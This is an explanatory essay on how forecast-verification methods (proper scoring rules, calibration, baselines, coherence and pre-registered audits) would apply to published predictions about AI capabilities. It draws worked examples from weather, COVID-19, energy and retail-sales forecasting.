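# What rigorous forecast evaluation would demand of published AI capability predictions

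## What it means to evaluate a forecast

Evaluating a forecast means comparing it with what later happened, under rules that other people can check and repeat. Meteorologists, who developed much of the method, call it forecast verification. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group, lists the reasons for doing it: to see whether forecasts are accurate and improving, to find out what the forecasters do wrong, and to tell which of several forecasting systems is best.

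Researchers answer surveys about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people, tournament forecasters put probabilities on the results of benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), analysts extend trend lines, and company leaders name the years in which they expect advances. To judge how much weight these predictions deserve, a reader needs a record of how earlier ones turned out, as a user of weather forecasts does. Weather services, epidemic modellers, energy agencies and sales forecasters keep such records by four standards. They score forecasts by fixed rules, compare them with simple baselines, require related forecasts to agree, and audit whole sets of forecasts once the outcomes are known.

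### From a claim to a question

Predictions like "AI will soon be able to do the work of a software engineer" are common, but nobody can score them. "Soon" sets no deadline, so the prediction can never fail. "The work of a software engineer" might mean fixing one bug or running a project for a year, so two years later a friendly reader and a hostile one will both find evidence for their view. The prediction also gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the speaker is nearly certain or guessing.

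Here is the same prediction in a form that allows a score. The test and the numbers are invented.

> There is a 70% chance that, by 31 December 2028, at least one AI system on sale to the public will complete 80% or more of the tasks in Test T, version 1, without human help. Each task takes an experienced software engineer about one working day. The organisation that runs Test T will settle the question on 15 January 2029, using its public results table. If it has withdrawn the test by then, the question is void.

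The new version has an event, a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that determine what outcome counts and who judges it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division in Prophet Arena, a test of how well language models forecast real events. It starts from a broad question, such as whom the US president will officially meet in 2025, and breaks it into propositions that must each resolve to yes or no, such as a meeting with Emmanuel Macron.

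Rewriting a broad claim as a narrow test loses some of its meaning. A system could pass Test T and still be a poor colleague, and a person who holds the broad view may object, often fairly, that the test misses the point. The remedy is to ask several narrow questions that together cover the broad claim, because a vaguer question only postpones the argument until the forecast is judged.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean by "good". Consistency is the match between what forecasters say and what they believe. Quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes, and value is the benefit that a decision maker gets from using the forecast. A forecast can easily be good in one sense and not in another. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality and almost no value.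 A forecast about an obscure AI benchmark can also be accurate but of little use. Forecast evaluation otherwise deals mostly with quality, though the first problem its inventors had to solve was one of consistency.

### Scoring rules and honest probabilities

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had learned to study the scoring system instead of the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and asked for a score that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". His answer was to take probabilities and square the errors. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is

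Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the figures in his paper run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

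The table shows why the error is squared instead of measured as the plain distance |p − x|. It gives the loss that a forecaster who believes the Test T event has a 70% chance should expect for different forecasts they could give.

| Reported probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
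| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under absolute error the honest answer of 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claiming certainty has an expected loss of only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Under the Brier score the honest answer costs 0.21 and false certainty 0.30. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for testing AI forecasters, give the general proof in one line. If the true belief is q and the report is p, the expected Brier score is

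(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term. The first is smallest when p equals q.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state their true probabilities, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from stating anything else. Counting right and wrong calls is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 70% expects the same count from stating 51%, 70% or 99%, because all three are treated as "yes". The count therefore gives forecasters no reason to state their true probability rather than another on the same side of 50%.

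Properness matters more when nobody else can know what the forecaster believes. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* points out that consistency, in Murphy's sense, is wholly under the forecaster's control and hard for anyone else to verify. A proper score gives the forecaster a reason to be consistent even when outsiders can't check. It cannot help if the forecaster gives no probability. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy as calling the habit of leaving uncertainty out "an extreme form of inconsistency".

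The last column of the table shows the other common rule for yes-or-no questions, the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gave an AI milestone a 1% chance, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which is nearly a tie, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Whether the second forecaster was much worse depends on what forecasts are for, and people disagree about that. Anyone who must insure against rare events will say yes. But under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0% for something that happens incurs an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. This is one reason tournament organisers often prefer the Brier score.

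Many AI forecasts concern a quantity, such as next year's top score on a benchmark. For these the usual tool is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard treatment of the subject, write it as a reward. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

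Here F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of y or less, x is the actual result, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS treats every possible threshold as a separate forecast of whether the result will be at or below it, and adds up the Brier scores for those forecasts. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast. If a forecaster names a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can compare point forecasts with full distributions. It also works for dates.

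Suppose four forecasters all expect a benchmark score of 60 and differ only in how sure they are. Three give normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

| Forecast | CRPS if the result is 62 | CRPS if the result is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 60, standard deviation 5 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| 60, standard deviation 10 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 60, standard deviation 20 | 4.8 | 9.0 |

If the result is 62, the fairly confident forecaster scores better than the very cautious one, who spread probability over results far from 62. If the result is 75, the very cautious forecaster scores better. In both cases, the forecaster who named one number scores worse than the forecaster with a standard deviation of 5.

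Often a forecaster publishes only a range, for example "80% likely to be between 50 and 70". The interval score handles that case. For a central range from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, it is

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the result falls outside the range)

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each point by which the result falls outside the range adds 10 to the score. The range 50 to 70 scores 20 if the result is 62, and 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if the result is 75. The range 40 to 80 scores 40 in both cases.

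A method's 95% ranges can contain the truth 95% of the time and be narrower on average than another method's, yet still be worse forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery showed this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a process whose variability changes from step to step. One method took its ranges from the true distribution at each step and covered 95.01% of results with an average width of 4.00. A second method, designed to make its ranges as narrow as possible on average, covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79. But its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55, because its ranges shrank to a single point when the process was most variable.

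Gneiting and Raftery also show how an improper scoring rule can reward worse forecasts. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, so the typical error was 1.55 times what their spread implied. Gneiting and Raftery then calculated how much to widen or narrow the spread to get the best score under each rule. Under the four proper rules, the best score came from multiplying the spread by between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the improper "linear score", which is the probability density the forecaster placed on the value that occurred, it came from shrinking the already overconfident forecasts to a twentieth of their width.

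### Calibration and sharpness

A single score combines calibration with the ability to separate likelier events from less likely ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier published an early check of calibration using 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. Higher probabilities did go with more rain, but those at the top of the scale were far too high, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

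A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If half of all questions of some type end in yes, a person who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which questions will end in yes. An informative forecast also needs sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast is. A range of 58 to 62, for example, is sharper than a range of 40 to 80. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a sharp forecast can be badly wrong. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) therefore argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated.

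Their simulation shows why both parts are needed. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome that scattered around it. An ideal forecaster saw the current state and used it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. The simulation recorded the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. These percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 for both forecasters, as they should for a calibrated forecaster. Yet the ideal forecaster's 95% ranges were 3.9 units wide and the climatological forecaster's were 5.5, and their expected CRPS works out at 0.56 and 0.80 respectively. A third forecaster was biased or too vague in every round, but its errors cancelled out and also produced an almost even spread. A good calibration chart is therefore weak evidence of forecast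 quality on its own, and weaker when it rests on a dozen forecasts.

For yes-or-no questions, Murphy found in 1973 that the Brier score splits into parts that separate these qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability; then, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov set it out,

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and b. It measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones and is unrelated to resolution criteria.

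Suppose three people forecast 100 questions, 50 of which end in yes. Anna says 50% for all of them and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Ben sorts them into two groups of 50 and says 80% for one and 20% for the other, which matches how often each group ends in yes. His resolution is 0.09 and his score is 0.16. Carla sorts them just as well but says 100% and 0%. Her overconfidence adds a calibration error of 0.04, which makes her score 0.20. Carla knows as much as Ben, so a user could repair her forecasts by moving them to 80% and 20%, but no adjustment would make Anna's useful because she gives every question the same probability.

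### Baselines and skill

Whether 0.16 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. In a history of forecast verification, Murphy describes an experimental programme of tornado forecasts whose results Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. More than 95% of the forecasts were correct. Critics soon noticed that, because tornadoes are rare, forecasting "no tornado" every time would also have been right nearly always.

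A baseline is a simple reference forecast that a serious forecast should beat. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

Skill score = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a forecast no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one. *Forecast verification* illustrates this with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters were right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It was dry on 260 days, so a baseline of forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time. The forecasters made 61 errors and the baseline 105, which gives a skill score of 0.42, a respectable result but much less impressive than 83% accuracy suggests.

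Brier made a similar comparison in his paper. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. But nobody knew the 30% figure in advance. With a plausible prior estimate of 20%, the constant forecast scores 0.44. The difference is small here, but it is important that a baseline use only the information forecasters had when they made their forecasts.

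Meteorologists usually compare forecasts with one of two baselines, as *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) noted. Climatology is the long-run average for the place and season. Persistence, or no change, is the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. AI has no equivalent of climatology, since benchmark scores do not vary around a stable average. The no-change baseline does apply to AI, where it predicts that next year's best score will equal this year's. Because scores keep rising, that forecast is easy to beat, so evaluators also need a trend baseline, which assumes that the recent rate of improvement continues.

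The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a forecast. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40 last year and is 55 now. For next year, a baseline of no change gives 55, and extending the trend gives 70. Two forecasters predict 65 and 75, and the result is 80. The forecast of 75 is closer to the result than either baseline, but the forecast of 65 beats only the baseline of no change.

| Forecast | Error | Skill against no change | Skill against trend |
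|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 55 | 25 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Trend: 70 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Forecaster A: 65 | 15 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Forecaster B: 75 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Forecaster A can truthfully report having removed 40% of the error of a standard baseline. A ruler and a pencil would have done better.

Trend baselines need their own rules because a trend can be drawn in many ways. If a score rose from 70 to 85 in the past year, a straight line puts it at 100 next year, while an S-shaped curve that flattens towards the maximum puts it at about 93. The evaluator has to fix the curve and the stretch of past data beforehand, so that the baseline can't be adjusted after the fact. For probabilistic forecasts, the baseline also needs a spread, which can be based on the size of past errors. On yes-or-no questions, a flat 0% for "nothing will change" is a poor baseline because its logarithmic penalty is infinite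 if the event happens. The historical frequency of comparable events is fairer. Where people bet on the outcome, the market price is a much harder baseline to beat, and Prophet Arena, by Yang and colleagues, uses it to judge language models.

Gneiting and Raftery point out two weaknesses of skill scores. First, dividing by the baseline's error generally makes the score improper, even if the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the incentive to misreport fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem is serious mainly in small sets. Second, skill scores only partly correct for differences in question difficulty, because the baseline may itself be better on some questions than on others. Raw scores don't correct for difficulty at all, so they are directly comparable only when forecasters answered exactly the same questions. A Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions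 may reflect less ability than 0.20 on hard ones.

### Coherence

Coherence is agreement among related forecasts. Anyone can check it on the day the forecasts are published, whereas scoring them or comparing them with a baseline has to wait until the outcomes are known.

The simplest consistency requirement is that forecasts of the parts add up to the forecast of the whole. Suppose an analyst expects AI systems to solve 100 problems on a test, but separately expects them to solve 40 in its algebra half and 50 in its geometry half. At least one of these numbers is wrong, since 40 and 50 make 90. In *Forecast reconciliation*, a review of methods for repairing inconsistent forecasts, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2024) call forecasts coherent when they satisfy constraints of this type. Organisations often have this problem because different people or models forecast the national total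 and the regional parts.

One repair is to trust the parts and lower the total to 90. Another is to trust the total and divide 100 in the ratio of 4 to 5, giving 44.4 and 55.6. Each throws away information. Least-squares reconciliation changes all three numbers, by the smallest amount (in squared terms) that makes them add up. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2022), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, give the general formula:

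ỹ = ŷ − WU(UᵀWU)⁻¹Uᵀŷ

The vector ŷ holds the original forecasts (100, 40, 50), ỹ holds the reconciled ones, and U holds the constraint (1, −1, −1), meaning the total minus the two parts. W holds weights that reflect how uncertain each forecast is. The gap between the total and its parts is 100 − 40 − 50 = 10. With equal weights, each of the three forecasts moves by a third of that gap, or 3.33. The total falls to 96.7 and the parts rise to 43.3 and 53.3, so the parts now sum to the total, apart from rounding.

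If the analyst's totals have been much less reliable than the parts, the total should move further. Giving it four times the error variance of each part yields a total of 93.3 and parts of 41.7 and 51.7. *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* reports that recent work has found projection methods of this kind more accurate than relying on the total alone or the parts alone.

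Reconciling the forecasts makes them more accurate as a set, as well as consistent. The true numbers have to add up, so by Pythagoras' theorem the equal-weights adjustment above cuts the sum of the three squared errors by exactly 33.3, whatever the outcome. If the truth is 98, 42 and 56, for instance, the sum falls from 44 to 10.7. A single forecast may still get worse, as the total does if the true total is 100.

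The most useful constraint on probabilities is that if event A implies event B, then B must be at least as likely as A. Scoring at least 90% on Test T implies scoring at least 80%, so the higher score can't be more likely. An event that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030, so the probability for the later date can't be lower. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to a first breakthrough, and an 80% chance to a second if the first occurs, must give the second at least a 40% chance overall.

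People and machines easily break these rules when they answer questions one at a time. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

Here too, an incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent one whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to A and 20% to B, although A implies B. Replacing both with 25% requires no further knowledge of the subject and lowers the sum of the two squared errors in every possible case: from 0.13 to 0.125 if neither happens, from 0.73 to 0.625 if only B happens, and from 1.13 to 1.125 if both do.

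Coherence is still a weak test. A forecaster can give 95% to one milestone and 97% to an easier one, satisfy every rule of probability, and see neither happen. Checking for coherence can therefore show that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

### What to settle before the outcomes are in

An ex post audit is a planned comparison of all forecasts in a defined set with their outcomes, which the auditor publishes whatever the result. Planning the comparison and including every forecast are the difficult requirements. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. Someone who saw only that person's record could mistake luck for skill, and would need the other 999 records to see that chance explains the perfect score.

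For an audit to mean much, the organisers need to fix several things in advance:

- the list of questions, each with its resolution criteria and judge
- the forecasts themselves, in a dated archive that nobody can edit (a forecast as it stood on a given date is a vintage)
- the scoring rule, and the way of averaging across questions
- the baselines and the data that they may use
- the treatment of void and disputed questions
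- the date on which the results will appear

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena has unusually strict rules for archiving forecasts. Each AI forecaster first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its answers and reveals the answers only after the deadline. Entrants therefore cannot copy one another, and a changed answer would no longer match its fingerprint. The outcomes come from a record that the organisers do not control. Most audits can do without the cryptography, because a public page with a reliable date stamp gives much of the same protection.

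An evaluation also needs a rule for revised forecasts. A forecaster who updates a week before the deadline will look better than one who committed two years earlier, so scoring only the latest version rewards waiting. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues collect forecasts at prescheduled times so that they can compare forecasts made equally far from the outcome. For AI milestones, the equivalent would be to score two-year-ahead forecasts separately from two-month-ahead ones. *Forecast verification* also warns against pooling unlike cases, since a large block of easy ones can hide failure on the rest.

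The outcome can be uncertain too. Rain gauge readings contain errors, but meteorologists mostly ignore them because they are small compared with forecast errors. Errors in benchmark results are not always small enough to ignore. If the answer key contains mistakes, or the result depends on how much computing time the system got, two careful judges may record different outcomes for the same model. The resolution criteria should therefore specify the version of the test, the permitted settings and which release of the results counts.

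Having enough forecasts is the hardest requirement to meet. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Few people have published 350 precise predictions about AI. The outcomes also tend to be correlated. A year of fast progress pushes up most benchmarks at once, so fifty questions from one year may carry little more information than a handful of independent ones. *Forecast verification* advises putting error bounds on scores, above all for rare events and small samples. With a single forecast, the bounds are so wide that they exclude almost nothing. If the system passes Test T by the end of 2028, a forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 and a rival who said 90% scores 0.01, but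 nobody can infer from those two scores which forecaster to trust next time.

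## How weather, epidemic, energy and sales forecasts are checked

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts within days, epidemic forecasters within weeks, and energy forecasters only after years. A shorter wait gives evaluators more forecasts to score, so they can conclude more. Many AI predictions are about events years away, so energy forecasting is the closest parallel, but weather and epidemic forecasting show what a full evaluation looks like.

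### Weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes an evaluation of its own forecasts every year. It chose the headline scores with its member states, and it draws the same charts each year so that readers can compare editions. One headline score is the share of temperature forecasts with large errors, defined as a CRPS above 5°C. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that this share fell from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

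Weather forecast errors can fall because the forecasts improve or because the weather becomes easier to predict. Haiden and colleagues therefore compare the forecasts with persistence, a baseline that assumes the weather will not change. The typical error of the six-day forecast recently reached a record low in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, persistence had also become slightly more accurate, so easier weather probably helped. In the northern hemisphere, the forecasts improved even though persistence had become less accurate.

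They make a similar comparison with forecasts from ERA5, a system whose underlying model ECMWF has left unchanged for years. When ECMWF's main rain forecasts lost skill from 2022, the ERA5 forecasts did too, which suggested that the cause was the weather, not a fault in the newer model. The comparison can also reduce the credit forecasters get. The average error in ECMWF's three-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position is now slightly under 150 km, the lowest so far. But the errors have stayed roughly constant relative to ERA5's for several years, so part of the record is due to an easier season.

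ECMWF issues an ensemble, a set of about 50 model runs from slightly different starting points. To check calibration, Haiden and colleagues test whether the spread among the runs matches the size of the actual errors. They also check coherence over time by measuring how much successive forecasts for the same day differ, since two widely different forecasts for Friday cannot both be accurate.

Weather centres also exchange scores under World Meteorological Organization standards. ECMWF leads overall, but Haiden and colleagues report, for example, that the German weather service has slightly lower errors on some one-day forecasts and that ECMWF's short-range ensemble rain forecasts are relatively weak. The ranking depends partly on what the forecasts are compared with. In the tropics, a centre that compares its forecasts with its own smoothed estimate of the atmosphere can get a lower error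 than one that uses a more detailed estimate. Smoothing helps less when forecasts are compared with weather balloon readings.

Fixed scores make it easy to judge a new method. ECMWF began running machine-learning forecasts in 2023 and scored them alongside those from its physics-based model. For the upper air, the machine-learning forecasts stay accurate about a third of a day longer. Haiden (2026) found that ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble typically makes 10–20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics between December and February.

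### Epidemics

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals sent it weekly forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 79 weeks of forecasts of reported US COVID-19 deaths.

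For each place and each of the next four weeks, a team submitted 23 quantiles, the death counts that it thought had a 1%, 2.5%, 5% and so on up to 99% chance of not being exceeded. The Hub kept every submission in a dated public archive. It told teams in advance that it would score forecasts against Johns Hopkins University's death counts, and a team with several models had to name beforehand the one it wanted scored. Teams sent or changed about 6% of submissions more than a day late, and for these they had to declare publicly that they were correcting a coding error and had used no newer data.

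The comparison included only models with complete forecasts for at least 25 places in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. Twenty-eight models qualified, with 556,050 predictions in total.

The 23 quantiles give a median and 11 ranges, the widest of which should contain the outcome 98% of the time. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the logarithmic score needs a full probability distribution, so it does not suit forecasts in this form. The Hub's evaluators used the weighted interval score (WIS), a proper score that combines the error of the median with the interval score of each range. With many ranges, the WIS approximates the CRPS, and like the CRPS it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

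Suppose two teams both give a median of 50 deaths. The cautious team gives a 50% range of 40 to 60 and a 90% range of 25 to 75. The confident team gives 48 to 52 and 45 to 55. If 30 people die, the cautious team's 50% range scores 60, which is 20 for its width plus 40 for missing by 10. Its 90% range contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 50. The median is wrong by 20. The weights are 1/2 for the median, 1/4 for the 50% range and 1/20 for the 90% range, so the weighted sum is 10 + 15 + 2.5 = 27.5. Dividing this by the number of ranges plus a half, here 2.5, gives a WIS of 11.

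| Forecast | WIS if 49 people die | WIS if 30 people die |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious team | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Confident team | 0.8 | 17.8 |
| A single number, 50 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Cramer and colleagues found that some real models behaved like the confident team. These models often ranked near the top or bottom because their narrow ranges scored very well when the median was close to the outcome and very badly when it was not.

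The baseline was a no-change forecast. Its median was the latest week's deaths, and its spread came from the size of past weekly changes. Cramer and colleagues divided each model's WIS by the baseline's, with an adjustment for how hard its particular set of forecasts was. A relative WIS below 1 means that the model beat the baseline. Of the 27 other models, 18 did and nine did not, although one of the nine was itself a deliberately naive model. These six show the range of results:

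| Model | Relative WIS | Relative error of the point forecast | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 93% |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 34% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 2.74 | 87% |

Covid19Sim-Simulator's point forecasts were 15% better than the baseline's, but its ranges were so narrow that its full forecasts were slightly worse. An evaluator who looked only at the point forecasts would have rated it above the baseline.

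The Hub's own ensemble was the best model overall. For most of the period, it took the median of all the teams' forecasts at each quantile. It was the only model to beat the baseline everywhere, and it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, though it was rarely the best forecast for a given week and place.

The models did worst when the epidemic changed direction. They generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling, and in some state-level waves the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Such turning points matter most, but Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on them could reward a model that always predicts dramatic change, because its false alarms would not count.

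Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. The error of the baseline, a no-change forecast, grew even faster, so more models beat it four weeks ahead (19) than one week ahead (11). Beating a no-change forecast is therefore less impressive at longer horizons.

Evaluators needed special rules for death counts because states revised them and sometimes reported a backlog all at once. Corrections made a weekly count negative 11 times, and Cramer and colleagues excluded those weeks. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated its whole evaluation with a second data source because the counts were uncertain, and the overall results held.

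### Energy

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, and compares old editions with what happened. For each of 31 measures, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives the average size of the error and the share of projections that were too high. The share matters because errors that always go the same way are a bigger problem than errors in random directions.

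Projections of total energy use were off by 9.2% on average, and 81% of them were too high. Projections of electricity from coal were off by 49%, and 98% were too high. Projections of solar power were off by 46% on average, and only 20% were too high. Each forecast was coherent, because EIA's model makes total generation match the demand for electricity. Coherence didn't prevent the errors and helped spread them, because a model that projects too little solar and gas has to fill the gap with other sources.

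EIA's averages mix forecasts for the coming year with forecasts for ten years later. For a fairer comparison, the table below takes only the projection for three years after each edition's date. It uses EIA's figures for every second edition from 2008.

| Edition | Year projected | Projected solar generation (billion kWh) | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2011 | 2.4 | 5.6 | −57% |
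| 2010 | 2013 | 10.4 | 17.2 | −39% |
| 2012 | 2015 | 20.3 | 39.0 | −48% |
| 2014 | 2017 | 36.8 | 77.3 | −52% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 86.7 | 106.9 | −19% |
| 2018 | 2021 | 159.0 | 163.7 | −3% |

All 12 editions from 2007 to 2018 were too low at this distance, and the first nine were too low by 30% to 57%. Incomplete data on small rooftop systems before 2014 account for part of the gap. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* describes how EIA's forecasts swung from early optimism to strong pessimism and back again.

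EIA audited itself throughout those years. Its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2015) describes the audit as yearly, and by the 2018 edition it took place every two years. But in 2022 EIA still described its comparisons for individual electricity sources as new, which suggests that the regular audit had long left out solar. Outside critics raised the issue instead, saying that EIA consistently underestimated both wind and solar. In its response, *Wind and Solar Data Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2016), EIA maintained that its past performance gave this argument little support, but its later solar figures do support it.

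EIA's main defence is that its central projection assumes current laws stay as they are. Congress repeatedly extended wind and solar tax credits that EIA had assumed would end. EIA calls the resulting bias a feature of the design, and it is right that a conditional forecast hasn't strictly failed if its condition wasn't met. However, a reader who wants to know how much solar power there will be needs a forecast that allows for likely changes in the law. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked its teams for that kind of unconditional forecast, though many did not fully provide it.

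Knowing about a bias eventually helped EIA, which made large changes to its renewable energy inputs from 2015 and then had smaller three-year errors. But its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) still lists familiar patterns across past editions: energy use grew more slowly than projected, coal fell faster, and wind and solar grew faster. Gas production in some years exceeded even the case EIA had designed to represent abundant supply. An audit can find a bias, but someone then has to decide to change the method. The retrospective also moves away from the old tables of percentage errors, which makes it harder to compare with earlier ones, and gives no date for the next edition.

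EIA's error tables don't include a simple baseline, but its figures are enough to construct several. Here are four ways to forecast 2018 solar generation from what was known for 2013 and 2014.

| Forecast | Billion kWh | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2014 | 28.9 | 64.5 |
| EIA's 2015 edition | 49.8 | 43.6 |
| Straight line through 2013 and 2014 | 75.7 | 17.7 |
| Same percentage growth as from 2013 to 2014 | 230 | 137 |
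| Actual | 93.4 | |

EIA's forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast but much less accurate than the straight line. It was also far more accurate than an exponential trend, which would have been a natural baseline given solar's growth. A single year cannot show which baseline is best in general, but an evaluator should fix the baseline beforehand because the
 comparison depends so heavily on it.

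A forecaster with a long archive can also use the spread of past errors, rather than their own confidence, to set the range around the next projection. EIA calculates this spread for each number of years ahead, from zero to 15.

### Sales

The M competitions, begun by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, give many teams the same data and score their forecasts against results they have not seen. For decades the main lesson was that simple methods are hard to beat. One of the simplest is exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values and gives recent ones more weight. The benchmark in the fourth competition, M4, averaged the forecasts from three versions of this method. The winning entry, described in Smyl (2020), *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network.

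M4 also showed that forecasters often leave out their uncertainty when reporting it is optional. Of more than 50 valid entries, only 18 gave ranges for all the series.

The fifth competition, M5, ran from March to June 2020 and used sales data from Walmart. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition*, the data covered sales from single items up to departments, product categories and stores in three US states. Entrants to the *M5 accuracy competition* submitted forecasts for the 30,490 lowest-level series, each for one product in one store. The organisers added these up to get forecasts for another 12,350 series, such as the total for a store, so the totals in every entry were consistent with its product forecasts.

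M5's measure, the weighted root mean squared scaled error, works in three steps:

1. For each series, divide the forecast's mean squared error by the mean squared error that "same as the day before" would have had on past data, and take the square root. A result of 1 means an error as large as the usual day-to-day change.
2. Within each of the 12 levels of the hierarchy, average these results, giving more weight to series that bring in more money.
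3. Average the 12 levels equally.

The first step makes forecasts for a slow-selling item comparable with forecasts for a whole state. The last step catches errors that are too small to notice in forecasts for single products but add up across a shop. If a team overestimates daily sales of each of a shop's 3,000 products by a tenth of a unit, its forecast for the shop is 300 units a day too high. Random errors would mostly cancel out in the total.

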